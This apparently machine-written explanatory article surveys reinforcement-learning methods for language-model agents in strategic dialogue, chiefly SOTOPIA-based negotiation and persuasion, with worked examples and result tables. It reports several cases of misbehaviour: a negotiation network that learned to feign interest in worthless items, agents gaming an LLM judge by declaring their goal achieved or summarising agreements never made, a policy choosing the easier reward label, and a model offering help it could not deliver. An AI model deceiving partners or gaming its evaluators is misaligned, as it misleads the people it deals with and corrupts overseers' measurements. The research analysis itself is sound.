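# Training language-model agents for strategic social interaction with private information and dialogue history

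## Two agents, private goals and a shared conversation

Language models can negotiate, try to persuade people and coordinate plans, and researchers train them to do these things better. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes one side of a conversation to pursue a goal. The conversation is strategic when the best thing to say depends on what the other side wants and how it will respond. Usually each side also has private information, which the other cannot see, such as its goal, a price limit or a secret. Both sides can see the dialogue history, which is everything they have said so far.

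These features make training harder than it is for mathematics problems, which often have an answer that a program can check and do not change while the model works on them. In a negotiation, every utterance changes the situation for the next, and the result comes only at the end, perhaps a dozen utterances after the one that decided it. A training method therefore has to identify which utterances contributed to the result, and it needs more computation as the history grows with every turn.

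### An apple stall

In an invented example, a seller of apples asks $2.00 a pound but would accept $1.60, and a buyer offers $1.50 but would pay $1.80. Neither knows the other's limit. Both would accept any price from $1.60 to $1.80, so a deal gives them a combined gain of 20 cents a pound. A price of $1.70 splits that gain equally, while $1.78 gives the seller 18 cents and the buyer 2.

The buyer and seller would both rather trade than not, so they have a reason to cooperate, but the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. The seller cannot tell from an offer of $1.50 whether the buyer would go up to $1.80 or stop at $1.55. Holding out earns the seller more money if the buyer would go to $1.80, but a buyer who would stop at $1.55 will not pay any price the seller would accept.

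### The conversation as a decision process

Most work in this area describes such a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a formal model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it sees only in part. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, a work on reward design, set out the parts, which at the apple stall look like this:

- The state sₜ is everything that is true at turn t: the scenario, both sides' private information and the dialogue history. It includes both price limits.
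- The observation oₜ is what one agent sees of the state. The seller sees the scenario, the $1.60 limit and the prices named so far, but not the buyer's $1.80. This is the agent's context.
- The action aₜ is an utterance, such as "I could do $1.85."
- The transition leads from one state to the next. It adds the agent's utterance to the history and then the partner's reply, say an offer of $1.65. The limits stay as they were.
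- The reward is a number for how well things went. For the seller it could be the sale price minus $1.60, or zero if there is no sale.

The policy π(aₜ | oₜ) is the model itself, which maps a context oₜ to a distribution over utterances aₜ. An episode is one complete conversation. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) define the goal of training as maximizing the expected reward at the end of the episode, with the expectation taken over both sides' utterances.

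From the seller's side, the buyer is part of the environment, so a different buyer means a different transition and, strictly speaking, a different problem. A score for social skill therefore always depends on the partner. In *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, pursued social goals against several partners. Its goal achievement was 33.5 per cent against a copy of itself, 38.4 per cent against the newer Qwen3-8B and 44.6 per cent against the much larger Qwen3.5-35B.

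The hidden part of the state leaves almost no trace. No price tag carries the buyer's limit, and nothing that happens at the stall discloses it unless the buyer does. But the limit influences what the buyer says, and the seller hears what the buyer says, so the dialogue history is the only evidence that accumulates. Suppose the seller starts out thinking a limit of $1.80 and a limit of $1.55 equally likely, then asks $1.85, and the buyer grumbles but stays. If four in five buyers with the higher limit would stay after hearing that price, and one in five with the lower limit, Bayes's rule gives the higher limit a probability of

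0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A language model does not have to calculate this sum, but a policy that sells well has to behave roughly as if it did. The policy also needs the whole dialogue history, not just the last line, because a buyer's offer of $1.65 is a concession if the previous offer was $1.50 but a retreat if it was $1.70. And a buyer who knows that the seller is listening for clues may say "I can't go over $1.60" to influence what the seller infers.

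Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the agent sees the full state. Yu and colleagues approximate this state with the dialogue history and the agent's own goal. The policy therefore cannot respond differently to two conversations that have the same words but different hidden limits. At best, it can learn the reply that does well on average over all the partners who might have produced those words.

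### SOTOPIA

Most of the research uses one simulated environment, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SOTOPIA*. Two agents play characters from a set of 40, each with an age, an occupation, a personality, values, some public information and a secret. A scenario puts them in a shared situation and gives each a private goal. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Unlike the two limits at the apple stall, these goals cannot both be fully met.

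How much the agents know about each other at the start depends on their relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing. Neither agent sees the other's goal, whatever their relationship.

On its turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people finish most of the tasks within it. The 90 scenarios cover negotiation, persuasion, collaboration and everyday friction, such as two people sharing one blanket. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

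After the episode, a language-model judge (GPT-4 in the original work) uses a rubric to give each agent a whole-number score on seven dimensions, with written reasons.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
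| Secret | −10 to 0 | Secrets or secret intentions given away |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Effect on the relationship and on reputation |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses |

The first of these is the goal score, which nearly every training study tries to raise. Studies also report an overall score, the average of all seven. Two of the scales have a maximum of 0 and two have a maximum of 5, so the overall score cannot exceed 40/7, or about 5.7. An overall score of 3.5 is therefore closer to the maximum than it would be if every scale went up to 10.

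SOTOPIA scores agents on keeping secrets. An agent that reveals nothing gets zero, and a disclosure can lower its score by up to 10 points. The judge's instructions cover secret intentions as well as biographical secrets, so a seller who announces "I'd take $1.60" may lose points as well as money. In one episode Zhou and colleagues describe, a model playing a prisoner had to persuade another prisoner to confess, and it opened by revealing that its own character had covered up a brother's crime. They also acknowledge that disclosure can build trust, so the same disclosure can lower an agent's secret score and raise its relationship score. Silence about one's limits is therefore proper conduct in SOTOPIA. Honesty has no scale of its own, and a lie lowers an agent's scores mainly if the judge treats it as a breach of social rules or as damage to the relationship.

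SOTOPIA-Hard is the difficult part of the collection, originally 20 tasks. Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks with the widest gap between the best plausible result for any model (three standard deviations above average) and the worst plausible result for GPT-4 (three below). Later studies use the same name for a set of 70 tasks, made up of 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. On the original 20, GPT-4 reached a goal score of 4.85 with human partners, while people playing with each other reached 6.15. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 over the whole collection with other models as partners.

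GPT-4 struggled partly because it handled its own private information poorly. When it was buying a phone with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at exactly $454, so haggling could only push the price above its target. A person in the same role opened at $400. GPT-4 also tended to offer compromises where people held on to their goals, and it used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

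When models were playing, GPT-4's goal scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, the highest of the seven dimensions, compared with 0.22 for secrets. Researchers used the goal score as a training signal mainly for this reason, but a judge's scores that match human ratings for untrained models may stop matching them once models are trained to raise those scores.

### How the training works

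Training usually starts with behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on example conversations. The trainer takes conversations between people or stronger models, cuts each into pairs of a context and the utterance that followed, and adjusts the model so that this utterance becomes more probable. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens, or word pieces, of the demonstrated utterance. After enough transcripts of market sellers, the model sounds like a market seller. Nothing in the sum depends on the price at which the apples sold.

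Reinforcement learning takes the sale price into account. The policy generates its own utterances, a reward scores the results, and the update makes each utterance more or less probable according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than expected in its context. If the seller, at a given point in the haggling, gets 8 cents above the limit on average, but gets 14 after a particular reply, that reply has an advantage of 6 cents. The expected result is subtracted because an easy-going buyer pays well whatever the seller says, so the raw reward would misattribute the effect of the buyer's temperament to the seller's words.

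The two algorithms that dominate this research differ mainly in where the expected result comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given context. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for SocialRL, the advantage at turn t is built up from differences of the form

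δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at that turn, V is the value model's prediction and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Say that V is 8 cents before the seller asks $1.85 and 11 cents once the buyer has come up to $1.65. No money has changed hands, so rₜ is zero, but with γ at 1 the utterance already shows a gain of 3 cents. PPO adds up these differences over the following turns with shrinking weights.

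PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. It compares the probability of an utterance under the new policy with its probability under the old one. If the utterance has a positive advantage, PPO ignores any increase beyond a set margin, which is 20 per cent in SocialRL. For example, the objective rewards raising the probability of a good reply from 0.10 to 0.12, but not raising it further in that update. Without this limit, a few conversations that went well by chance could ruin a model that took a long time to train.

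GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a 2024 algorithm from research on mathematical reasoning, does without the value model. It samples a group of n replies to the same context, obtains a reward for each, and sets the advantage of reply i to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the buyer has just offered $1.50 and the policy writes four replies for the seller. One gives in at once and names $1.60. Two repeat the asking price in different words. The fourth asks how many pounds the buyer wants and offers $1.80. If they earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the fourth reply more probable and the other three less so, the surrender most of all. Had all four earned 0.4, none would have differed from the mean and the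 policy would have learned nothing from the group.

This avoids the need for an additional network, but it requires several replies to the same context. These are easy to collect when the contexts come from stored conversations, but harder when each reply leads to a different conversation.

### From *Deal or No Deal?* to SOTOPIA-π

The basic pattern of imitation followed by reinforcement is older than today's language models. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers who had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw only their own values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole collection. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The reward could therefore be calculated from the item values and the agreed split, without a judge.

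Small neural networks that imitated the workers wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because they were too willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the network negotiated thousands of times with a frozen copy of the imitator, and training reinforced its words according to the points it won. They kept the copy frozen because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. Regular supervised training also guarded against this drift. The second remedy was planning. Before speaking, the network wrote ten candidate turns, simulated five continuations of each and chose the candidate with the best average result.

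| Training and planning | Points against the imitator (own–partner's) | Points against people (own–partner's) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4–5.5 | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1–4.2 | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3–5.1 | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3–4.2 | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

The gains are large against the imitator, but most of them disappear against people when failed negotiations count as zero. Reinforcement learning alone scored 4.3 points with people, below the 4.7 of plain imitation. The combined system outscored its human partners but scored slightly less than the imitator had, because more than four in ten of its negotiations failed. People often preferred no deal to giving in to a machine that kept rephrasing the same demand. The simulated partner had not behaved that way, so the policy had learned transitions, in the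 terms of the decision process, that differed from those it met with people.

While bargaining, the network also feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it, though nobody had designed it to do so. In one dialogue, the hats were worth 5 points each to the network and everything else was worth nothing. It asked for the books along with the hats, then "conceded" the books and finished with all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this and called it deception. The workers in the training data had mostly been honest, so the network probably didn't learn this by imitating them.

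SOTOPIA widened the field from dividing items such as hats to social life in general, but only a judge could supply the reward. Zhou and colleagues built it as a test and suggested that others might train on the judge's ratings. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did so in *SOTOPIA-π*, though without full reinforcement learning. For each round of training, GPT-4 invented 100 new social tasks, and agents played each task with ten different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated the conversations for goal completion, and the better-rated ones became training data for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one variant, both speakers were GPT-4, so Mistral-7B learned by behaviour cloning on filtered conversations. In the other, which they call self-reinforcement, the model learned from the better-rated of its own conversations.

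Over all SOTOPIA tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the partner, the untrained model had a goal score of 5.07. Self-reinforcement alone raised it to 5.83 and cloning alone to 7.27. Cloning followed by self-reinforcement reached 7.62, level with GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model, and less from training on the model's own selected successes. On the hard tasks, the judge again scored the trained model close to GPT-4, at 5.71 against 5.89, but human raters saw a wider gap, 4.29 against 5.25. The judge's score exceeded the human one by 0.64 points for GPT-4 and by 1.42 for the model trained on the judge's preferences. Human raters did find the trained model better than the untrained one in believability, relationships and respect for social rules, though secret-keeping did not change.

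Better data would reduce the limits of this kind of filtering but not remove them. The filter selects whole conversations, so the model is trained on everything the speaker says in a conversation that passes, good and bad. Suppose an apple seller reveals that her lowest acceptable price is $1.60, but the buyer is unusually generous and still pays $1.78. The transcript scores well, and the model is trained to imitate the mistake. Another seller might probe skilfully, discover that the buyer cannot go above $1.55 and let the customer go, but that transcript is discarded because there was no sale. The model learns nothing from rejected conversations, not even what to avoid.

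Cloning also cannot credit a reply that nobody in the data gave. Wang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SocialRL, call the results fluent but limited by the coverage of the data, a limit that matters most when a partner does something the demonstrators never encountered. Self-reinforcement eases this limit slightly because the model generates its own training data, but in SOTOPIA-π it did so in a single pass. The SOTOPIA-π paper acknowledges that its offline method "cannot improve iteratively" and names online reinforcement learning such as PPO as the next step, provided that someone finds a way to avoid the cost of using a large language model for every rating.

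## Training on single turns sampled from conversations

Single-turn training applies reinforcement learning to conversations one utterance at a time. The trainer takes a stored context, has the policy write a reply, scores the reply immediately and updates the policy. The partner never responds to the reply, and the next example may come from a different conversation. This divides a long interaction into many small problems, each with one answer and one score, as in mathematics training.

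*Adaptive Social Learning* describes the procedure in detail. Its algorithm, AMPO (adaptive mode policy optimization), adds a term to GRPO so that the model also learns how much to reason before it speaks. Wang and colleagues chose to train on single turns mainly to save computation.

### From stored conversations to updates

AMPO's training material comes from the 410 scenarios of SOTOPIA-π, none of which appear in the tests. Wang and colleagues set aside 100 for behaviour cloning and 310 for reinforcement learning, and gave each scenario five pairs of characters. The procedure then has six steps:

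1. **Clone.** Qwen2.5-72B, an open model about ten times the size of the policy, plays both sides of the 500 cloning tasks. For each scenario and each role, the trainers keep the two conversations with the highest goal scores. This gives 4,000 examples, from which the policy learns by imitation.
2. **Collect.** The cloned policy holds conversations with itself on the 1,550 reinforcement-learning tasks.
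3. **Cut.** The trainers split these conversations into contexts, each ending just before an utterance. A judge scores progress at every turn, and the trainers use its scores to choose 2,057 contexts.
4. **Sample.** The policy writes 16 replies to each context.
5. **Score.** The judge rates how far each reply advances the speaker's goal. Replies in the wrong format get a fixed penalty, and long ones lose part of their reward.
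6. **Update.** The algorithm compares each reply with the other 15 and makes the better ones more probable, while a small penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned model. It then discards the replies and moves on.

A run consists of 800 updates with 16 contexts each, and goes through the stored contexts roughly six times. The policy writes about 205,000 utterances in total, or about 16 for each context, and the judge scores them without anyone having to generate a partner's replies. Qwen2.5-72B is the judge during training, and GPT-4o scores the final tests. Wang and colleagues used two different models to save money and to make it harder for the policy to succeed by learning only what one particular judge scores highly.

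A context contains the scenario, both characters' backgrounds, the speaker's own goal and the dialogue history. The partner's goal appears as "Unknown", though the judge receives both goals. In the published examples, the context also includes the partner's secret. In one, Leo runs into a former girlfriend, and his context states that she is secretly studying magic, which SOTOPIA would normally hide from him. A policy doesn't need to learn to draw out or guess a secret that is already in its context, so this training exercises reasoning about hidden goals more than about hidden facts.

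### Rewarding progress

The judge scores the goal from 0 to 10 before the reply and again after it. If s is the score before and s′ the score after, AMPO first calculates

ĝ = (s′ − s) / (10 − s) if the score rises or stays the same,

ĝ = (s′ − s) / s if it falls,

and then sets the reward to (ĝ + 1) / 2, which always lies between 0 and 1.

A reply that raises the score from 4 to 7 gains three of the six points still available, so ĝ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. Raising it from 8 to 9 gains one of the two remaining points, so the reward is also 0.75. A reply that lowers the score from 4 to 2 loses half of the speaker's points and gets a reward of 0.25. A reply that leaves the score unchanged gets 0.5.

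The scaling accounts for the shrinking room for improvement as a conversation goes well. With raw differences, raising a score of 4 halfway to the maximum would count three times as much as raising an 8 halfway, and the last steps of a negotiation would produce very little signal. Wang and colleagues wanted a useful and stable signal at every stage.

GRPO's normalisation already makes part of this adjustment. All 16 replies to a context start from the same score s, so if none of them lowers it, dividing by 10 − s scales every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. For example, if four replies starting from 4 reach scores of 4, 5, 5 and 7, the progress rewards are 0.50, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.75, and the plain scores divided by ten are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Both sets give advantages of −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61.

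The two kinds of reward do differ when some replies help and others hurt. At a score of 8, a one-point gain is half of the points still available, while a one-point loss is only an eighth of the current score. An utterance with an even chance of either receives an average reward of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for one that changes nothing. At a score of 2, the same gamble averages 0.41. The progress reward thus favours risk-taking at high scores and caution at low ones. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' report that a model trained without it became "overly cautious when close to goal completion".

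The penalty on long replies multiplies the reward, so it also affects plain scoring and the progress reward differently. At a score of 8, plain scoring gives 0.8 for a reply that leaves the score unchanged and 0.9 for one that raises it by a point, and a slightly shorter reply can outweigh that gap. The progress reward gives 0.5 and 0.75, so advancing the goal usually matters more than saving a few words.

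### Which moments to keep

Since the conversation never continues, the policy learns only from the contexts that the trainers choose. Wang and colleagues sort contexts by turn and by whether the speaker has reached the goal, which they define as a score above 8. They keep every context from the first six turns where the goal is unmet. They also draw three contexts at random from the later turns of each conversation, two where the goal is unmet and one where it has been met.

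In a 20-turn conversation that reaches its goal after turn 14, uniform sampling would take 30 per cent of its contexts from the first six turns. AMPO's rule would keep all six of those contexts, two of the eight difficult ones that follow, and one of the last six, in which the speaker only has to avoid spoiling the result. Two thirds of the sample would therefore come from the opening, where the speakers set the tone and establish what each side wants. The difficult later contexts give the policy examples of being stuck, and a few easy ones are enough for it to learn how to finish. The final set of 2,057 contexts averages only 1.3 per task, far fewer than this rule would yield from full-length conversations, so the trainers must have thinned the material further or used only some of the tasks.

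Wang and colleagues tested both design choices by training one version only on contexts after a fixed turn and another on absolute scores instead of progress. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B playing with a copy of itself.

| Training | Goal score, all tasks | Goal score, SOTOPIA-Hard | Overall score, SOTOPIA-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 8.22 | 7.14 | 3.47 |
| AMPO | 8.95 | 7.85 | 3.54 |
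| AMPO, later contexts only | 8.58 | 7.12 | 3.32 |
| AMPO, absolute scores | 8.65 | 7.21 | 2.91 |

On the hard tasks, each change removed nearly all of the improvement that reinforcement learning had made over cloning. With absolute scores, the overall score fell well below the cloned model's, so the policy achieved its goal scores by doing worse on other dimensions.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the result for later contexts that the model lost its capacity for long-term planning, but it may simply have learned to skip reasoning, since many late contexts are easy. Its output shrank from 647 tokens per turn to 139, which means it had mostly stopped reasoning before it spoke. Another version, which they trained never to reason, scored 7.08 on the hard tasks, almost the same as this model.

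Even carefully selected contexts all come from the cloned model talking to itself, and they stay the same for the whole run. If the policy gets better at bargaining, it will get into situations that the cloned model never reached, so it won't have practiced them.

### AMPO's scores

Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. They report that the trained Llama reached a goal score of 8.06 on SOTOPIA-Hard, 15.6 per cent higher than the 6.97 of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both scores come from self-play, in which each model's partner is a copy of itself. Two agents that have learned to reach agreements can make each other's task easier. With GPT-4o as the partner for both models, the trained Llama scored 7.68, which is 10.2 per cent higher than GPT-4o's 6.97.

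| Model and training | SOTOPIA-Hard, self-play | SOTOPIA-Hard, GPT-4o as partner | All tasks, GPT-4o as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 | 8.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 6.21 | 5.90 | 6.71 |
| with cloning | 7.14 | 7.15 | 8.25 |
| with cloning and GRPO | 7.44 | 7.20 | 8.52 |
| with cloning and AMPO | 7.85 | 7.50 | 8.60 |
| Llama3.1-8B, untrained | 5.11 | 6.21 | 7.68 |
| with cloning | 7.21 | 7.14 | 8.29 |
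| with cloning and GRPO | 7.59 | 7.30 | 8.63 |
| with cloning and AMPO | 8.06 | 7.68 | 8.75 |

As in SOTOPIA-π, most of the improvement comes from behavior cloning. On the hard tasks with GPT-4o as partner, cloning accounts for 1.25 of Qwen's 1.60-point gain and 0.93 of Llama's 1.47-point gain. After cloning alone, both models score above GPT-4o.

The GRPO rows show the effect of the single-turn procedure alone, because GRPO uses the same contexts, rewards and judge as AMPO and differs only in how it calculates the advantage. On the hard tasks with GPT-4o, plain GRPO added 0.05 points to the cloned Qwen and 0.16 to the cloned Llama. The gains over all tasks were larger, at 0.27 and 0.34. Rewarding single turns alone therefore helps only a little when the tasks are hard and the partner is unfamiliar, and most of AMPO's gain over cloning in that setting depends on its extra term for choosing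 how much to reason. In self-play on the hard tasks, GRPO raised the goal score but slightly lowered the overall score for both models.

### Other tasks, judges and people

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models, without further training, on two other benchmarks. One of them, DEMO, was made largely by the same team and has 2,000 dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. Nearly three quarters are non-cooperative. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as partners, AMPO raised average goal scores by 0.16 to 0.42 points over the untrained models. Its lead over GRPO was at most 0.16 points.

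NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games from other researchers, measures profit, which is easier to interpret than a judge's scores. GPT-4o was the partner throughout. In a buying and selling game, AMPO raised Qwen's average profit from 11.90 to 17.94 and Llama's from 3.12 to 15.57. GPT-4o's profit also rose, from 1.97 to 6.02 against Qwen and from 0.70 to 8.43 against Llama. The price only moves money between buyer and seller, so a rise in both profits suggests that the trained models completed many more deals.

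The ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses, shows a similar pattern. Qwen's average rose from 14.23 to 35.71 and GPT-4o's from 18.45 to 43.52, but Qwen still came out ahead in only 28.4 per cent of the games. The ability to reach an agreement apparently carried over from SOTOPIA more than the ability to get the larger share. GRPO again achieved most of these gains, with profits of 16.75 for Qwen and 14.99 for Llama in the buying and selling game. The comparison has no row for cloning alone, and cloning may have taught the models to close deals before reinforcement learning began.

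To check whether the results depended on the judge, Wang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama3.1-70B rescore Qwen's results, and both also scored AMPO above GRPO. On the hard tasks, AMPO's lead was 0.41 points with GPT-4o as judge, 0.31 with Claude and 0.14 with Llama. The ranking therefore does not depend on using GPT-4o, but the size of the scores depends on the judge. Claude gave AMPO 7.31 and Llama gave it 8.58, a larger difference than any produced by reinforcement learning. Nobody has validated these two judges against human ratings in SOTOPIA.

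Three human annotators, who did not know which model had produced which conversation, also preferred AMPO to GRPO, the cloned model and DSI (an earlier supervised method) on goals, relationships and material benefits. Pairs of annotators agreed on 73 per cent of the comparisons. The annotators were asked to consider the outcomes for both characters, so their judgements reflect the overall quality of the conversation and only partly how well one agent pursued its private goal.

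The annotators also looked for reward hacking and found none. Their checklist listed patterns that Wang and colleagues had seen in their experiments, such as a speaker announcing "My goal has been fully achieved" or summing up an agreement that nobody had made. The checklist would catch an agent that writes this openly for the judge, but it could miss one that earns points through warm but empty assurances.

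### LHRL-VGR: a strategy before each utterance

In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) keep AMPO's progress reward and its way of choosing contexts, which takes all the early turns where the goal is unmet and only a few later ones, but split each turn into two steps. The policy first thinks and writes a strategy of 20 to 50 words with an objective. It then writes the utterance from the strategy, without seeing the thinking. For the apple seller, a strategy might be to ask about quantity in a friendly way without offering a lower price yet, with the objective of finding out whether the buyer can go above $1.60.

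The training algorithm, LHRL-VGR, rewards both the strategy and the utterance. For each context, the policy writes eight strategies. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicts how the rest of the conversation would go under each one and scores the outcome from 0 to 5. It gives up to 2 more points if the strategy contains both a clear instruction and an objective. The policy also turns each strategy into one utterance, whose progress reward counts towards the strategy's reward. Finally, the policy writes eight utterances for the best-rated strategy, and their rewards are compared with one another as in GRPO.

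If the judge's eight goal scores have a variance above 0.3, the utterances receive the progress reward. Otherwise, they receive a score for how well they follow the strategy. In both cases, a multiplier lowers the reward for repeating phrases from the speaker's previous utterance.

This switch is used because the judge's scores are noisy. Wang, Chong and colleagues took 50 dialogues and made eight versions of each with trivial differences, such as an extra space or a changed punctuation mark. The judge's scores for these versions had variances of up to 0.6. GRPO magnifies such noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Four replies with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7 get the same advantages as four with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 9, although the first set may differ only by chance. The judge gives whole-number scores, and the variance of eight scores that differ by at most one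 point cannot exceed 0.3. The threshold therefore stops the policy from learning from one-point differences. Some noise still affects training, since trivial changes alone can produce a variance of 0.6.

With GPT-4o as partner, Qwen2.5-7B trained with LHRL-VGR reached a goal score of 8.78 over all tasks and 7.65 on SOTOPIA-Hard, compared with 8.60 and 7.50 for AMPO with the same base model. The small lead may not come from the algorithm, since LHRL-VGR cloned GPT-4o rather than Qwen2.5-72B and used a different judge for its rewards. Comparisons within the study are more informative. On the hard tasks, the cloned model scored 7.11, and training both strategies and utterances with goal progress as the only reward raised this to 7.23. Training only the utterances gave 7.20, while training only the strategies gave 7.45, so better wording added little once the policy had chosen a strategy.

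Wang and colleagues also removed each of the rewards in turn:

| Reward removed | Goal score | Relationship score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 3.40 |
| Predicted outcome of the strategy | 7.20 | 2.96 |
| Goal progress of the utterance | 7.21 | 3.39 |
| Goal progress passed back to the strategy | 7.25 | 3.10 |
| Completeness of the strategy | 7.41 | 3.27 |
| Following the strategy | 7.50 | 3.32 |
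| Avoiding repetition | 7.59 | 3.37 |

The predicted outcome matters most, for both the goal and the relationship. Repetition barely affects the average, but it can ruin a single conversation. In one example without a repetition penalty, two colleagues planning a team activity kept exchanging the same two thank-you messages from turn 14 to turn 19.

Two other ways of choosing between the rewards worked less well. When GPT-4o labelled each context in advance as goal-oriented or social, the hard-task score was 7.18. When the policy labelled each turn itself, the score was 7.05, lower than the cloned model's. This policy had an incentive to choose the label whose reward was easier to earn, and after about 50 training steps it was labelling every turn social. The study attributes this to the different scales of the two rewards. As a result, the policy's utterances were rewarded for following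 the strategy and no longer for advancing the goal, though its strategies were still rewarded for goal progress.

### Can single turns teach long-range strategy?

Wang and colleagues argue that AMPO accounts for long-term goals in each turn, although a policy trained on one utterance at a time might be expected to favour immediate gains. The training contexts contain the whole dialogue history and come from every stage of a conversation. The reward measures progress towards the final goal instead of the quality of the reply in isolation. The model's longer forms of reasoning also include stating its goal, and the deepest includes comparing several strategies and predicting their consequences.

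Experiments support parts of this case. In the ablations, removing the early contexts or the progress reward lowered goal scores. A version that always used the deepest form of reasoning scored 7.62 on the hard tasks, compared with 7.08 for the version that never reasoned. These components help, but it is unclear whether they do so by making the policy plan ahead, because goal scores can also rise when a model writes better individual replies.

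The other support for training on single turns is argument or illustration. Wang and colleagues cite earlier dialogue systems that learned turn by turn, which shows that the approach is common. They also report that the trained model reasons most at the start, using its deepest form of reasoning in 53 per cent of the first four turns. This pattern is equally consistent with a model that plans ahead and with one that reasons deeply whenever its goal is unmet, as it nearly always is at the start.

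The paper's last piece of evidence is a single conversation in which Samuel, a software developer, helps a chef who cannot pay his bills. Samuel moves from sympathy to practical offers and then to a timetable, which looks like a plan. But one of the offers is an introduction to "a few connections in the catering industry", and Samuel's profile doesn't mention any. In single-turn training, a judge can reward such an offer as soon as the policy makes it, and the conversation never continues to the point where Samuel would have to make the introduction.

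Whether the training rewards foresight depends largely on what the judge's score measures. The progress reward has nearly the same form as PPO's difference V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with the judge in place of the value model. If the judge's score predicted how the conversation would end, the progress reward would favor moves that help later. But AMPO prompts the judge to rate how well the participants have achieved their goals "based on previous interactions", so the score measures results so far.

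Suppose the apple seller wants $1.70 and the buyer has offered $1.50. Asking how many pounds the buyer wants may leave the score at 4 and receive a reward of 0.5. Dropping to $1.65 at once might raise the score to 6 and receive 0.67. If the question would have led to a sale at $1.75 three turns later, single-turn training would not reveal this. The judge scores each utterance before the partner replies, so the reward reflects a question's later benefit only if the judge predicts it.

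LHRL-VGR comes closer to testing this, because its judge must predict the final outcome of each strategy. The drop from 7.63 to 7.20 without those predictions suggests that the reward can add foresight to single-turn training. But that foresight comes from the judge, so the policy also learns the judge's mistakes about how partners behave.

SOTOPIA-RL and SocialRL disagree about how far training on single turns can improve whole conversations. SOTOPIA-RL (Yu and colleagues) scored 7.17 on SOTOPIA-Hard using a reward model built with hindsight, and concludes that single-turn training can improve whole conversations if the rewards are suitable. SocialRL (Wang and colleagues) argues that optimising each utterance independently misses how early moves shape later results. In SocialRL's tests with Qwen2.5-7B, average goal achievement was 47.4 per cent for cloning, 48.6 per cent for SOTOPIA-RL's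 single-turn method and 52.3 per cent for SocialRL's training on whole conversations. SocialRL also used different rewards, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole difference.

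## Dividing the credit for an outcome among utterances

A SOTOPIA conversation ends with one goal score, but single-turn training needs a reward for every utterance. The final score is a poor guide to the quality of any one utterance, because a conversation can succeed despite a clumsy remark or fail despite a clever one. The luck would average out only over many conversations. Suppose asking a certain question raises the expected final score by 0.3 points, while scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2. A trainer would need about 350 conversations with the question and 350 without it to distinguish its effect from chance.

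AMPO and LHRL-VGR avoid this problem by having a judge score each reply before the partner answers. Other methods let the conversation finish and then work out how much each utterance contributed.

### SOTOPIA-RL: rewards with hindsight

Yu and colleagues start with conversations in which GPT-4o plays both sides. GPT-4o then reads each finished conversation and marks how important every utterance by one agent was to the outcome, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant one. These marks become shares between 0 and 1, and the reward for utterance aₜ in conversation τ is

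rₜ = G × A(aₜ, τ),

where G is the final score and A is the share. The shares do not have to add up to 1, so two utterances can both get full credit. The judge knows the goal of the agent it is marking but not the partner's. Its instructions tell it to gauge an utterance by the partner's response, and to give little credit to anything said after the agent has reached its goal.

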